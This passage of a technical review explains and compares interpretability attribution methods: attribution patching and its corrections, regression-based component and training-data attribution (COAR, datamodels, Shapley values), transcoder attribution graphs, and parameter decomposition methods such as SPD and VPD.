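Corrupting the edge that was the worst outlier raised the model's preference for the right answer slightly, but the estimated increase was far too large. Syed and colleagues moved the edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and plotted the output. The curve rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as the sigmoid does between 0 and 3, so the tangent at the clean end overestimated the change. The curves for the other outliers they examined had the same shape.

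EAP nevertheless recovered circuits that people had found by hand better overall than ACDC, a search that uses real patches. Finding a circuit only requires ranking the right edges near the top, and rough scores can be enough for that. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

### Repairs for particular errors

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching ranks too low, and traced them to two causes. One is saturated attention. A head matches a query vector from one token against key vectors from others, and a function called softmax turns the matches into attention weights that sum to 1. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, softmax is flat and the gradient for the query is close to zero, even if the corrupted query would send the attention elsewhere. Their method, AtP*, computes the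 new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

Σ (patched weight − clean weight) · ∂*f*/∂(weight).

Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To disrupt the cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. The neuron then gets a large score whenever the blocked layer carries one of the cancelling effects. This correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellations differ between prompts. It may matter more in current models than in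 GPT-2, given the evidence that neighbouring layers often write in opposite directions.

Other fixes change the backward pass. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) targets self-repair. Its method makes attention weights more even during the backward pass and treats the normalisation's divisor as a constant. It needs about as much compute as EAP.

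*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for scoring input features. Its rules turn the nonlinear parts of a transformer into linear ones with fixed coefficients. For example, a common activation function multiplies its input *x* by a factor that depends on *x*. The rule holds that factor constant, so the coefficient is the ratio of output to input rather than the slope of the tangent. Similar rules freeze the attention weights and the normalisation.

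This method needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with the new method. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because freezing the attention weights cuts the route by which an S-inhibition head steers a name mover's attention. The rules also have to suit the architecture, so a new kind of layer may require a new rule.

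### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error itself. With *δ* = *a′* − *a*, continuing the Taylor expansion gives

true change = ∇*f* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder,

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. Their corrected score adds the middle term:

∇*f* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*.

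Differentiating the number ∇*f* · *δ* once more gives the vector *Hδ* without computing the whole matrix, though it requires a second backward pass. Unlike plain attribution patching, the correction needs a separate calculation for each component.

In the sigmoid example, the extra term is −0.184 and the corrected estimate is −0.320, which is closer to the true effect of −0.453 but still too small in magnitude. Splitting the patch into *K* smaller steps and correcting each one shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of *K*². Three steps, starting at 3, 2 and 1, give −0.453.

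Zhang and Wang report that a single correction removes 72–90% of the error for attention heads, 56–67% for neurons measured before their activation function and 2–7% for neurons measured after it. They average the error over the five components with the largest true effects, then divide by the range of true effects. Their main comparison shows smaller gains, as in these examples (errors in percent).

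| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too slow |
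| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too slow |

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a span such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Across all 14 pairings of model and task, one correction reduces the error by a median of about a quarter, and the reduction reaches the 72–90% range in only one pairing. On Pythia-410M, the correction more than doubles the error because the patch is too large for a single step.

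Integrated gradients, applied here to each head separately, should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.26% with 10 points and about 18.5% with 35. Some of the remaining error probably comes from something other than the curvature that these methods correct.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinear functions later in the network. For neurons before activation, the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. But the gains by component type do not fit this conclusion well. Only the neuron's own activation function separates its value before activation from its value after, so if later layers caused most of the error, the correction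 should help in both places.

The same calculation gives a reliability score, |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2|∇*f* · *δ*|), which compares the correction with the original estimate. A high score warns that the estimate may be unreliable. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Across 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but most flagged components were false alarms.

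A low reliability score doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. The sigmoid has no curvature at 0, so for the patch from 0 to 3 the score is 0 and the correction adds nothing, even though the estimate of 0.75 is far too high.

### Unstable rankings

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG and RelP on the same examples in current open models and found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores. Near-ties among unimportant components could explain some of the disagreement, but the two methods' circuits also differed. Their overlap for the same task, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either), was 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

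Better gradients can remove only part of this instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that scores vary from input to input even under exact patching, in tests of GPT-2 small on two tasks. Circuit discovery averages these scores over a finite dataset and applies a cutoff, so small fluctuations can produce different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that different sentence templates for one task activate different circuits, so part of the variation reflects real differences in what the model does. Its alternative edge score, CEAP, gave circuits at least as stable as those of EAP-IG when the prompts were resampled.

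*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices such as the ablation method, the corrupted prompts and the output measure. The resulting circuits were still more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove one source of variation, the corrupted prompt. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, uses paraphrases instead.

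1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases.
2. For the attention part and the MLP part of each layer, stack the 100 averaged gradients and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of their squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how well the gradients in its part of the layer agree across prompts.

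They tested the ranking with real patches on GPT-2 small. On the six tasks in their main comparison, it was about as good as the rankings from EAP and EAP-IG, or better. Its top ten heads for the indirect-object task all belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, as do EAP-IG's top ten. The task loss still compares a right answer with a wrong one, so users of the method must still choose that contrast. A gradient with respect to the weights does not estimate the effect of replacing an activation, so the evidence linking the method to patching comes from tests like these.

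### When to check with a real patch

Kramár and colleagues use the gradient scores only to decide what to patch first. They then patch components in order of score, replacing each estimate with a measured effect. This quickly exposes components that scored too high, since each check takes one forward pass per pair of prompts. A study should run this check on any component it names as important.

Components just below the cutoff are also worth patching, because small errors there change which components belong to the circuit. So are components with a high reliability score, and queries and keys in heads with saturated attention. Estimates for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small are known to be poor. A few patches may be enough to fix most of the error. Zhang and Wang's follow-up with Zheng, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026),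 found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. Their method uses a small number of real patches to learn the pattern of errors and correct the scores of components they did not patch.

A low score is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, but patching every low-ranked component would take about as much computation as patching without the approximation. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed. This limit assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can fail when one component compensates when another is patched.

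## Fitting a linear model to many random removals

Comparing random groups with and without a component can check a ranking, and with enough groups it also gives every component a score without using gradients. The same procedure scores training examples if researchers retrain the network instead of ablating it.

For an output *f* and *n* parts, it works as follows.

1. Draw a random subset of the parts to keep, and write it as a list *m* of zeros and ones.
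2. Record the output *f*(*m*), which takes one forward pass for components and one training run for training examples.
3. Repeat for many subsets.
4. Choose the intercept *b* and the scores *wᵢ* that minimise Σ (*b* + Σ *wᵢmᵢ* − *f*(*m*))², where the outer sum runs over the sampled subsets.

Each subset helps to estimate every score, because every part is either in it or out of it.

### Components: COAR

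Shah and colleagues call the version for components COAR (component attribution via regression). They set the weights of the ablated components to zero, use the margin as the output, and fit a separate set of scores for each test image. They tested it on three image classifiers, two of them trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Network | Images | Components | Share ablated | Random ablations |
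|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

The share of filters ablated is a compromise. The two ResNets lost much of their accuracy when 15% of their filters were ablated, so scores fitted at that share would describe a damaged network. Ablating 1% barely changes the outputs, which leaves little variation to fit.

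On new random ablations of 5% of the ResNet-50's filters, the predicted and true margins had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out scores, the best of four baselines. At a correlation of 0.65, the scores account for only about 42% of the variation between ablations, and the rest is due to interactions and estimation error. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of the filters, the same share they used to fit the scores. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

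The comparison with leave-one-out isn't quite fair, because COAR used 100,000 forward passes per image on ImageNet and leave-one-out needs only 22,720. But COAR still did better there with a fifth of its samples, or 20,000 passes, so the extra passes don't explain its lead. On CIFAR-10, COAR stayed ahead with a tenth of its samples, but those 5,000 passes are about twice what leave-one-out needs.

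Shah and colleagues also tested two language models. For GPT-2, they scored 64,512 weight vectors on short synthetic stories, using 200,000 random ablations of 2.5% of the vectors. They measured the average margin over all tokens in a story. The correlation was 0.85 at that share, 0.89 when they ablated 1% and 0.83 at 5%. For Phi-2, a larger model that they tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, they grouped the weight vectors into 55,552 blocks of ten and used 100,000 ablations. The correlation was 0.66 at both 1% and 2.5%, and 0.58 at 5%. GPT-2 may have been easier to predict because averaging over a whole story smooths out unusual effects on single tokens. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and I know of no reason to expect the same figures from a frontier model.

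### Training examples: datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues fit the same formula to training data. A datamodel for one CIFAR-10 test photograph has 50,000 scores, one for each training photograph. Most of these photographs should have no noticeable effect on the prediction, so they add a penalty to the squared error:

average squared error + *λ* Σ |*wᵢ*|.

This is the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. They choose *λ* separately for each test photograph by checking the fit on held-out networks. Without the penalty, a fit to all 300,000 networks predicted new outputs worse than a fit to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

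The 300,000 networks were those trained on random halves. Ilyas and colleagues also trained 1.5 million on random tenths of CIFAR-10, 750,000 on fifths and 600,000 on three-quarters. With a second dataset of satellite images, the total comes to about four million networks. (The fractions here are the share kept, whereas COAR's are the share ablated.)

Because training is random, two networks trained on the same subset still give different margins. Write *f̄*(*m*) for the average output over many training runs on subset *m*. The expected error of a datamodel *g* then splits into two parts:

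E[(*g* − *f*)²] = E[(*g* − *f̄*)²] + E[(*f* − *f̄*)²].

The second part is training noise, which no function of the subset can predict. One network per subset is enough to fit the datamodel, because the noise averages out over many subsets. But in testing, even a perfect datamodel would look inaccurate if its predictions were compared with single networks. Ilyas and colleagues therefore trained 100 networks on each held-out subset and compared the datamodel's prediction with their average output.

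The resulting correlation of more than 0.99 isn't comparable with COAR's 0.65. The higher figure was computed over all the test photographs together, so it's high partly because some photographs have a high margin whatever the subset. For COAR, Shah and colleagues compute a correlation for each image and then average them.

Random subsets are also an easy test, because people who use attribution scores usually want to remove particular examples. Ilyas and colleagues removed 10 to 1,280 training images chosen for their likely effect on a given test image, then retrained. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images, again pooled over test images. Scores fitted to random halves of the training set therefore also worked for almost complete training sets.

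They then used the scores to look for small sets of training images whose removal would flip a prediction. For about half of 300 test photographs, the estimated set had at most 250 images, or 0.5% of the training data. When they retrained without the estimated set, the prediction flipped for over 90% of the 300 photographs. To flip a fifth of the predictions, datamodels needed to remove 40 images per photograph, while the best alternative method needed to remove more than 600.

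### What a fitted weight measures

Saunshi and colleagues use harmonic analysis, which splits a function of many on-off switches into separate contributions from single switches, pairs, triples and so on. Suppose each part stays with probability *p*, independently of the others. Rescale each switch to have mean 0 and variance 1:

*zᵢ* = (*mᵢ* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Any output can then be written in exactly one way as

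*f* = *c*₀ + Σ *cᵢzᵢ* + Σ *cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ* + …,

continuing up to the product of all *n* switches. The products are uncorrelated with one another, so no term can make up for the loss of another. The best additive fit keeps the constant and the single-switch terms as they are and drops everything else. Converted back to zeros and ones, the weight of part *i* is

*wᵢ* = *cᵢ* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

and this equals the average change in the output when part *i* joins a random subset of the other parts. A regression weight is therefore a leave-one-out effect averaged over many contexts. (COAR and datamodels draw subsets of a fixed size instead of switching each part independently, but with thousands of parts the difference is small.)

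Ilyas and colleagues had proved a related result for random halves. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang scored a training example by how much more often networks trained with it got a test image right than networks trained without it. This score is the unpenalised regression weight, rescaled. It predicted outputs much worse than datamodels did. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing penalty, the smaller number of networks and the use of right-or-wrong outputs instead of margins.

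Because the weight is an average over contexts, it depends on *p*. In the earlier example with parts A and B, if either part is enough, removing A changes the output only when B is missing, so A's weight is 1 − *p*. If the output needs both parts, removing A changes it only when B is present, so A's weight is *p*. In both cases, removing A and B from the intact model lowers the output by 1. The table compares this drop with the one the weights predict.

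| Share kept | Weight if either suffices | Predicted loss without both | Weight if both are needed | Predicted loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Nearly 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The last row is leave-one-out. COAR on ImageNet is fairly close to this because it keeps 95% of components, so a component with a backup still gets a low score. Regression measures the effects of a component and its backup well only if the random removals often include both.

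Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training images. An ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky has many near-equivalents in the training set. If each random subset keeps most of the data, enough of these images always remain that the datamodel gives none of them much weight. Smaller subsets can leave out the whole group, and the datamodel then spreads the group's effect over its members. An unusual photograph may depend on only a handful of training images, and then larger subsets work better, because small ones nearly always lack some of them. For one test image, the datamodel fitted to subsets with a tenth of the data found near-duplicates in the training set that the datamodel fitted to half the data had missed. For other images, the datamodel fitted to half the data found near-duplicates that the other missed.

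### Why the additive form works, and where it fails

Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have very little justification for assuming additivity, and they leave open why it works. It probably works partly because random subsets of the same size are much alike. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important parts and the output follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−10(*q* − 0.5))), where *q* is the share of parts kept. If each part is kept with probability 1/2, *q* will almost always lie between 0.45 and 0.55, where the curve is nearly straight. At 0.55, the true output is 0.622, and a straight line through the middle gives 0.625. At 0.9, the true output is 0.98, but the line gives 1.5. An additive model can therefore fit the sampled subsets very well and still make large errors on subsets of very different sizes.

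COAR behaves much as this picture suggests. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for the ImageNet ResNet-50 with 5% of components ablated, and again with 10%. The 5% scores predicted the effects of small ablations better, and the 10% scores were better for large ones. A gentler intervention also keeps the predictions accurate over a wider range of ablation sizes. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the chosen filters on CIFAR-10 instead of zeroing the weights, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares from 1% to 40%.

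Saunshi and colleagues offer a more general argument, based on how stable the output is. Draw a random training set, then make a second one by leaving each example's status alone with probability *ρ* and drawing it afresh otherwise. Let *h*(*ρ*) be the average product of the two outputs. In terms of the expansion above,

*h*(*ρ*) = *c*₀² + *ρB*₁ + *ρ*²*B*₂ + …,

where *Bₖ* is the sum of the squared coefficients for groups of *k* examples. Interactions involve at least two examples, so partly redrawing the set shrinks their contribution by a factor of *ρ*² or more. It follows that

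interactions' share of the mean square ≤ (1 − *h*(*ρ*)/*h*(1)) / (1 − *ρ*²).

If the two networks' outputs are nearly the same, the right-hand side is small, and so are the interactions. Two large random training sets ought to produce similar networks, so their similarity seems a natural explanation for additivity.

I find it only half convincing, because Saunshi and colleagues compared stability with the quality of the linear fit at *ρ* = 0.05, where the two training sets are almost unrelated and *h* is close to *c*₀². High stability there mostly means that the output varies little compared with its average, and a constant would also fit such an output well.

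Their second result is more useful in practice. Measuring *h* at several values of *ρ* and fitting a polynomial gives *c*₀² and *B*₁ separately, and the rest of *h*(1) is due to interactions. The number of networks this takes depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the training set. Researchers can therefore check whether an additive fit is worthwhile before computing one. Nothing in the argument is specific to training data, so the same check should work for components.

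Additivity is most likely to fail when someone removes a whole group on purpose. Saunshi and colleagues derive the average effect of deleting a chosen group from a random subset. The additive prediction misses one term for each interaction inside the group, and an interaction among *k* parts enters with the factor

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*k*/2).

At *p* = 0.5 the factor is always 1, which may be one reason why datamodels fitted to random halves predicted the effects of chosen removals so well. At *p* = 0.95 it is 19 for a pair and 361 for a group of four, so an interaction too small to notice in random ablations can dominate the result of a deliberate one. A high correlation on random 5% ablations is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a researcher deletes an entire circuit.

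### Shapley values

The Shapley value averages the same weight over every possible share kept:

*φᵢ* = ∫₀¹ *wᵢ*(*p*) d*p*.

For two parts that duplicate each other, the integral of 1 − *p* is 1/2, as before. Regression therefore puts more weight on subsets near one chosen size, while the Shapley value weights all sizes equally.

The two methods also differ in the conditions they satisfy. *Data Shapley* (2019), Ghorbani and Zou's paper on scoring training examples, claims that its three fairness conditions determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. This isn't quite right, because unpenalised regression weights at a fixed *p* also meet all three. At *p* = 1/2 these weights are the Banzhaf values. No constant factor converts them to Shapley values, because the two differ for three redundant parts but both give 1 to a part that always adds 1. A fourth condition, that the scores add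 up to the difference between having every part and having none, singles out the Shapley value. Regression weights fail this condition, as the two duplicates with a weight of 0.05 each show.

The lasso also violates one of the three conditions. Saunshi and colleagues show that it moves every coefficient a fixed distance towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. An example can therefore score zero on each of two outputs but have a positive score on their sum.

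The fourth condition matters mainly for dividing credit. This is the usual aim in the game that *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes, where the players are training examples and the payoff is the model's performance on test data.

Shapley values for training data take a lot of computation to estimate. A single random ordering of CIFAR-10 requires training 50,000 networks and gives only one noisy estimate of each example's value. If the same number of networks were trained on random halves of the dataset, each example could be assessed by comparing about 25,000 networks trained with it to about 25,000 trained without it. An example's Shapley value also depends on the rest of the dataset, so it can change when records are added. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) addresses this dependence by averaging an example's value over datasets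 drawn from the same source.

For components, each evaluation takes little compute, and Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* reduces the number of evaluations further with an adaptive sampling algorithm. They used the scores to find neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities and neurons that make a network vulnerable to attack. The choice of subsets is a bigger worry than the compute. The Shapley value weights every subset size equally, so 85% of the weight falls on networks missing more than 15% of their components, and Shah and colleagues found that zeroing that many filters already seriously damages a ResNet. A component's Shapley value may therefore reflect how the network fails when damaged more than how it works when intact.

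### Interactions and cheaper fits

The obvious improvement is to add a term *wᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ* for each pair of parts. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026), which studies networks that classify jets (the sprays of particles that collisions produce), argues for also adding terms for groups of three or more. If all three pairs in a trio have strong links, pairwise terms cannot show whether the cause is one joint effect of the three or three unrelated effects of two.

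The number of terms makes this difficult. COAR's smallest network has 2,306 components, which form about 2.7 million pairs, and the ResNet-50 has 258 million pairs. Estimating that many weights from 100,000 ablations requires strong assumptions about which pairs matter.

*GRASP* (2026), a method for scoring pretraining data, avoids the problem by computing its interaction terms from a fixed formula instead of fitting them to removals. Adding these terms to an additive predictor raised the average rank correlation with the true effects of training subsets from 0.086 to 0.360, which still leaves most of the ordering unexplained. The terms helped most at high learning rates, where the effects of different examples on a training step are less additive. The same correction helped much less with a different set of base scores, so interaction terms do not always fix poor scores.

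Another way to cut the number of terms is to use fewer, larger parts. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) treats whole training tasks as the parts and replaces the linear fit with kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new subset from the outputs of similar subsets, and can capture interactions without listing them. The paper also shows that when interactions between pairs of tasks are close to zero, the weights of the linear fit approximately match influence functions, and the number of random subsets needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks.

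Other methods keep the linear form but are designed to need less computation. TRAK, for example, estimates datamodel-like scores for training examples from far fewer trained networks. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which scores pieces of a language model's input without a new regression for each output. It uses a small number of random ablations on each of many training cases to learn one rule that computes the weights from the model's attention. COAR, by contrast, fits tens of thousands of scores from scratch for every image. A similar rule for components would need some easily computed measurement that predicts their effects, as attention does for pieces of text.

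## Learning the components instead of assuming them

Patching, its gradient approximations and COAR all score parts that a researcher chose in advance, such as heads, neurons, filters or rows of a weight matrix. People build networks from these units, but training doesn't force each function into its own unit. Several heads can share a computation, and a single neuron can take part in several unrelated ones. Ablating that neuron removes its contribution to all of them, so its score mixes their effects.

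One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the neurons' activations and that feature's direction. The result is 1 if that feature is present and about −0.5 if one of the others is, and a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the −0.5. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. But all three features change the first neuron's activation, so no score for that neuron describes any one of them.

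A function can also span layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread over several layers. Researchers have tried to learn better units from a network's activations and, more recently, from its weights.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input *x*, using many more features than the layer has inputs but activating only a few at a time:

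*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *ŷ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.

Each column *dᵢ* of *W*_d is the vector that feature *i* writes to the residual stream when it is active. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the activations:

‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + *λ* Σ *zᵢ*.

A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs an activation from itself, so it doesn't show how the layer turns its input into its output.

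In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to trace circuits through these features in language models. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted it to image generators.

1. Run the model and save its attention weights, the divisors of its normalisation layers, the transcoders' activations and the error of each transcoder.
2. Replace every MLP with its transcoder plus the saved error, and freeze the attention weights and divisors. The new model gives the same output as the original on this input.
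3. Pick a target feature and run a backward pass from its value before the ReLU. Hold the MLP outputs constant, so that gradients flow only through the residual stream and the frozen attention.
4. Score each earlier feature as *Aᵢ* = *zᵢ*(*g* · *dᵢ*), where *g* is the gradient at the place where the feature writes.
5. Repeat the backward pass for the most important sources, then discard weak nodes and edges. The result is an attribution graph.

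Freezing makes everything between two features linear, so before pruning, the scores add up exactly to the target's value, apart from a constant. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and *g* · *dᵢ* = 0.5 contributes 1.5. If the input embeddings and the transcoders' errors contribute 0.5 each, the total is 2.5.

Each error appears in the graph as an error node with the score *e* · *g*, where *e* is the saved error. The score measures how much of the target's value came from what the transcoder missed. No edges lead into an error node, so the graph cannot show which earlier features produced that part. In the example, a fifth of the target's value has no further explanation. Because the attention is frozen, the graph also shows what a head carried between tokens but not why the head attended where it did.

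The sum is exact only for this input and only while the same features are active. Suppressing a feature may redirect attention or activate other features, so Mazur and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features during image generation. Computing one graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a high-end processor. Even after they merge nodes that represent the same feature at different positions, a typical graph has 900 to 1,000 nodes and about 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Pruning removes roughly nine-tenths of the edges and raises the average relative error by about four percentage points.

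In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that a transcoder, as a new and wider network, can imitate a layer by computing something the layer doesn't compute. The best-known symptom is feature splitting, in which a transcoder given more features tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. In the extreme case, it could assign a separate feature to every training example, which would reproduce the layer's outputs without explaining anything about how the layer works.

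### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and splits its weights into components that add up to it. A component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network, so it can span any set of heads, neurons and layers. Bushnaq and colleagues require four things of the components:

- They sum to the network's parameters.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
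- Anyone can ablate the remaining components in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

A small matrix shows the idea. Let *W* have the rows (3, −1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two pieces:

| | First row | Second row | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | | |
| Piece 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
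| Piece 2 | (2, −2) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

Each piece has rank one, so it takes the dot product of the input with one direction and scales another direction by the result. For the input (1, 1), piece 2's dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so its output is zero. Piece 1's dot product is 2, and its output is (2, 4), which is the full output of *W*. Removing all or half of piece 2 therefore doesn't change the output. But setting any single entry of *W* to zero does, so someone who ablated individual weights, rows or columns would conclude that this input uses the whole matrix.

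Each requirement rules out a useless decomposition. The sum requirement alone would allow one component per weight. Without the simplicity requirement, the entire network could count as a single component, and every input would need only that one. The rule about combinations excludes a lookup table, which would have one invented component for each training input that gives the right output on that input, plus a last component to make the sum correct. The right component would always reproduce the output with everything else ablated, but not with some of the other invented components partly switched on.

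### From gradient attributions to adversarial ablations

Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this family, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD gives every component *P_c* a full set of weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, adds up the *k* highest-scoring ones, and runs the network with only those. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

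- the mean squared difference between the network's parameters and Σ *P_c*;
- the difference between the original output and the output with only the top *k* components;
- Σ |*λ*|^*p* over the singular values *λ* of the active components' matrices, with *p* between 0 and 1. This pushes each component towards fewer ranks and fewer layers.

APD recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why it was impractical for larger ones. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The user has to choose *k* without knowing how many mechanisms an input needs, and APD works only for a narrow range of settings. It also relies on gradient attribution, whose errors may cause it to select the wrong components to train.

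Their replacement, SPD (June 2025), splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σ *u_c v_c*ᵀ.

A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with about 2.4 million for a full copy of the matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. Subcomponents that work together can then be grouped into full components.

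SPD also replaces the gradient scores and the choice of *k* with a learned causal importance *g_c* between 0 and 1. A small neural network predicts it for each subcomponent and input. SPD then draws a random number *r_c* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

*m_c* = *g_c* + (1 − *g_c*)*r_c*.

A subcomponent with *g_c* = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with *g_c* = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The main loss is the difference between the outputs of the original network and the randomly ablated one, computed both with all layers ablated at once and with one layer ablated at a time. SPD also keeps APD's loss on the sum. It adds the penalty Σ |*g_c*|^*p* because without it, SPD could match the output perfectly by marking every subcomponent as important.

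Causal importance measures how much of a subcomponent has to stay. Unlike a usual attribution score, it has no sign and doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the earlier case where either of two parts, A and B, is enough to produce the output, B can take any value if A stays at full strength. The lowest valid importances are therefore 1 for one part and 0 for the other. The choice of which part gets the 1 is arbitrary, whereas leave-one-out effects and Shapley values treat the two parts alike. If the output needs both parts, both get an importance of 1.

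Random ablations test only the average case, which turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Suppose an input has 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents, half of which add 0.1 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.1. Under random masks, these effects mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.3. Keeping every positive subcomponent and ablating every negative one moves it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without guarding against this, they found ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the network's predictions worse than random guessing.

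Their version of April 2026, VPD (for adversarial parameter decomposition), therefore uses gradient ascent to search for the values of *r_c* that damage the output most, and trains against those as well. It also fixes a failure of simplicity. One rank-one subcomponent can serve two unrelated computations that never occur on the same token, and the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them. VPD adds

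(1/*N*) Σ *s_c* log₂(1 + *s_c*),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the batch and *s_c* is the sum of |*g_c*|^*p* over those tokens. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens contributes about 9,970 to the sum. Two subcomponents that each cover 500 of them contribute about 8,970 together, so splitting now pays.

The full loss has five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
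|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the most damaging ablations found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Change in output under random ablations | 0.5 |
| Importance | Too many important subcomponents per token | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on too many tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Remainder | Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10⁷ |

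VPD treats any remainder as one more component per matrix, so the components always sum exactly to the original matrix. This extra component has a causal importance of zero by definition, which discourages solutions that put useful computation there.

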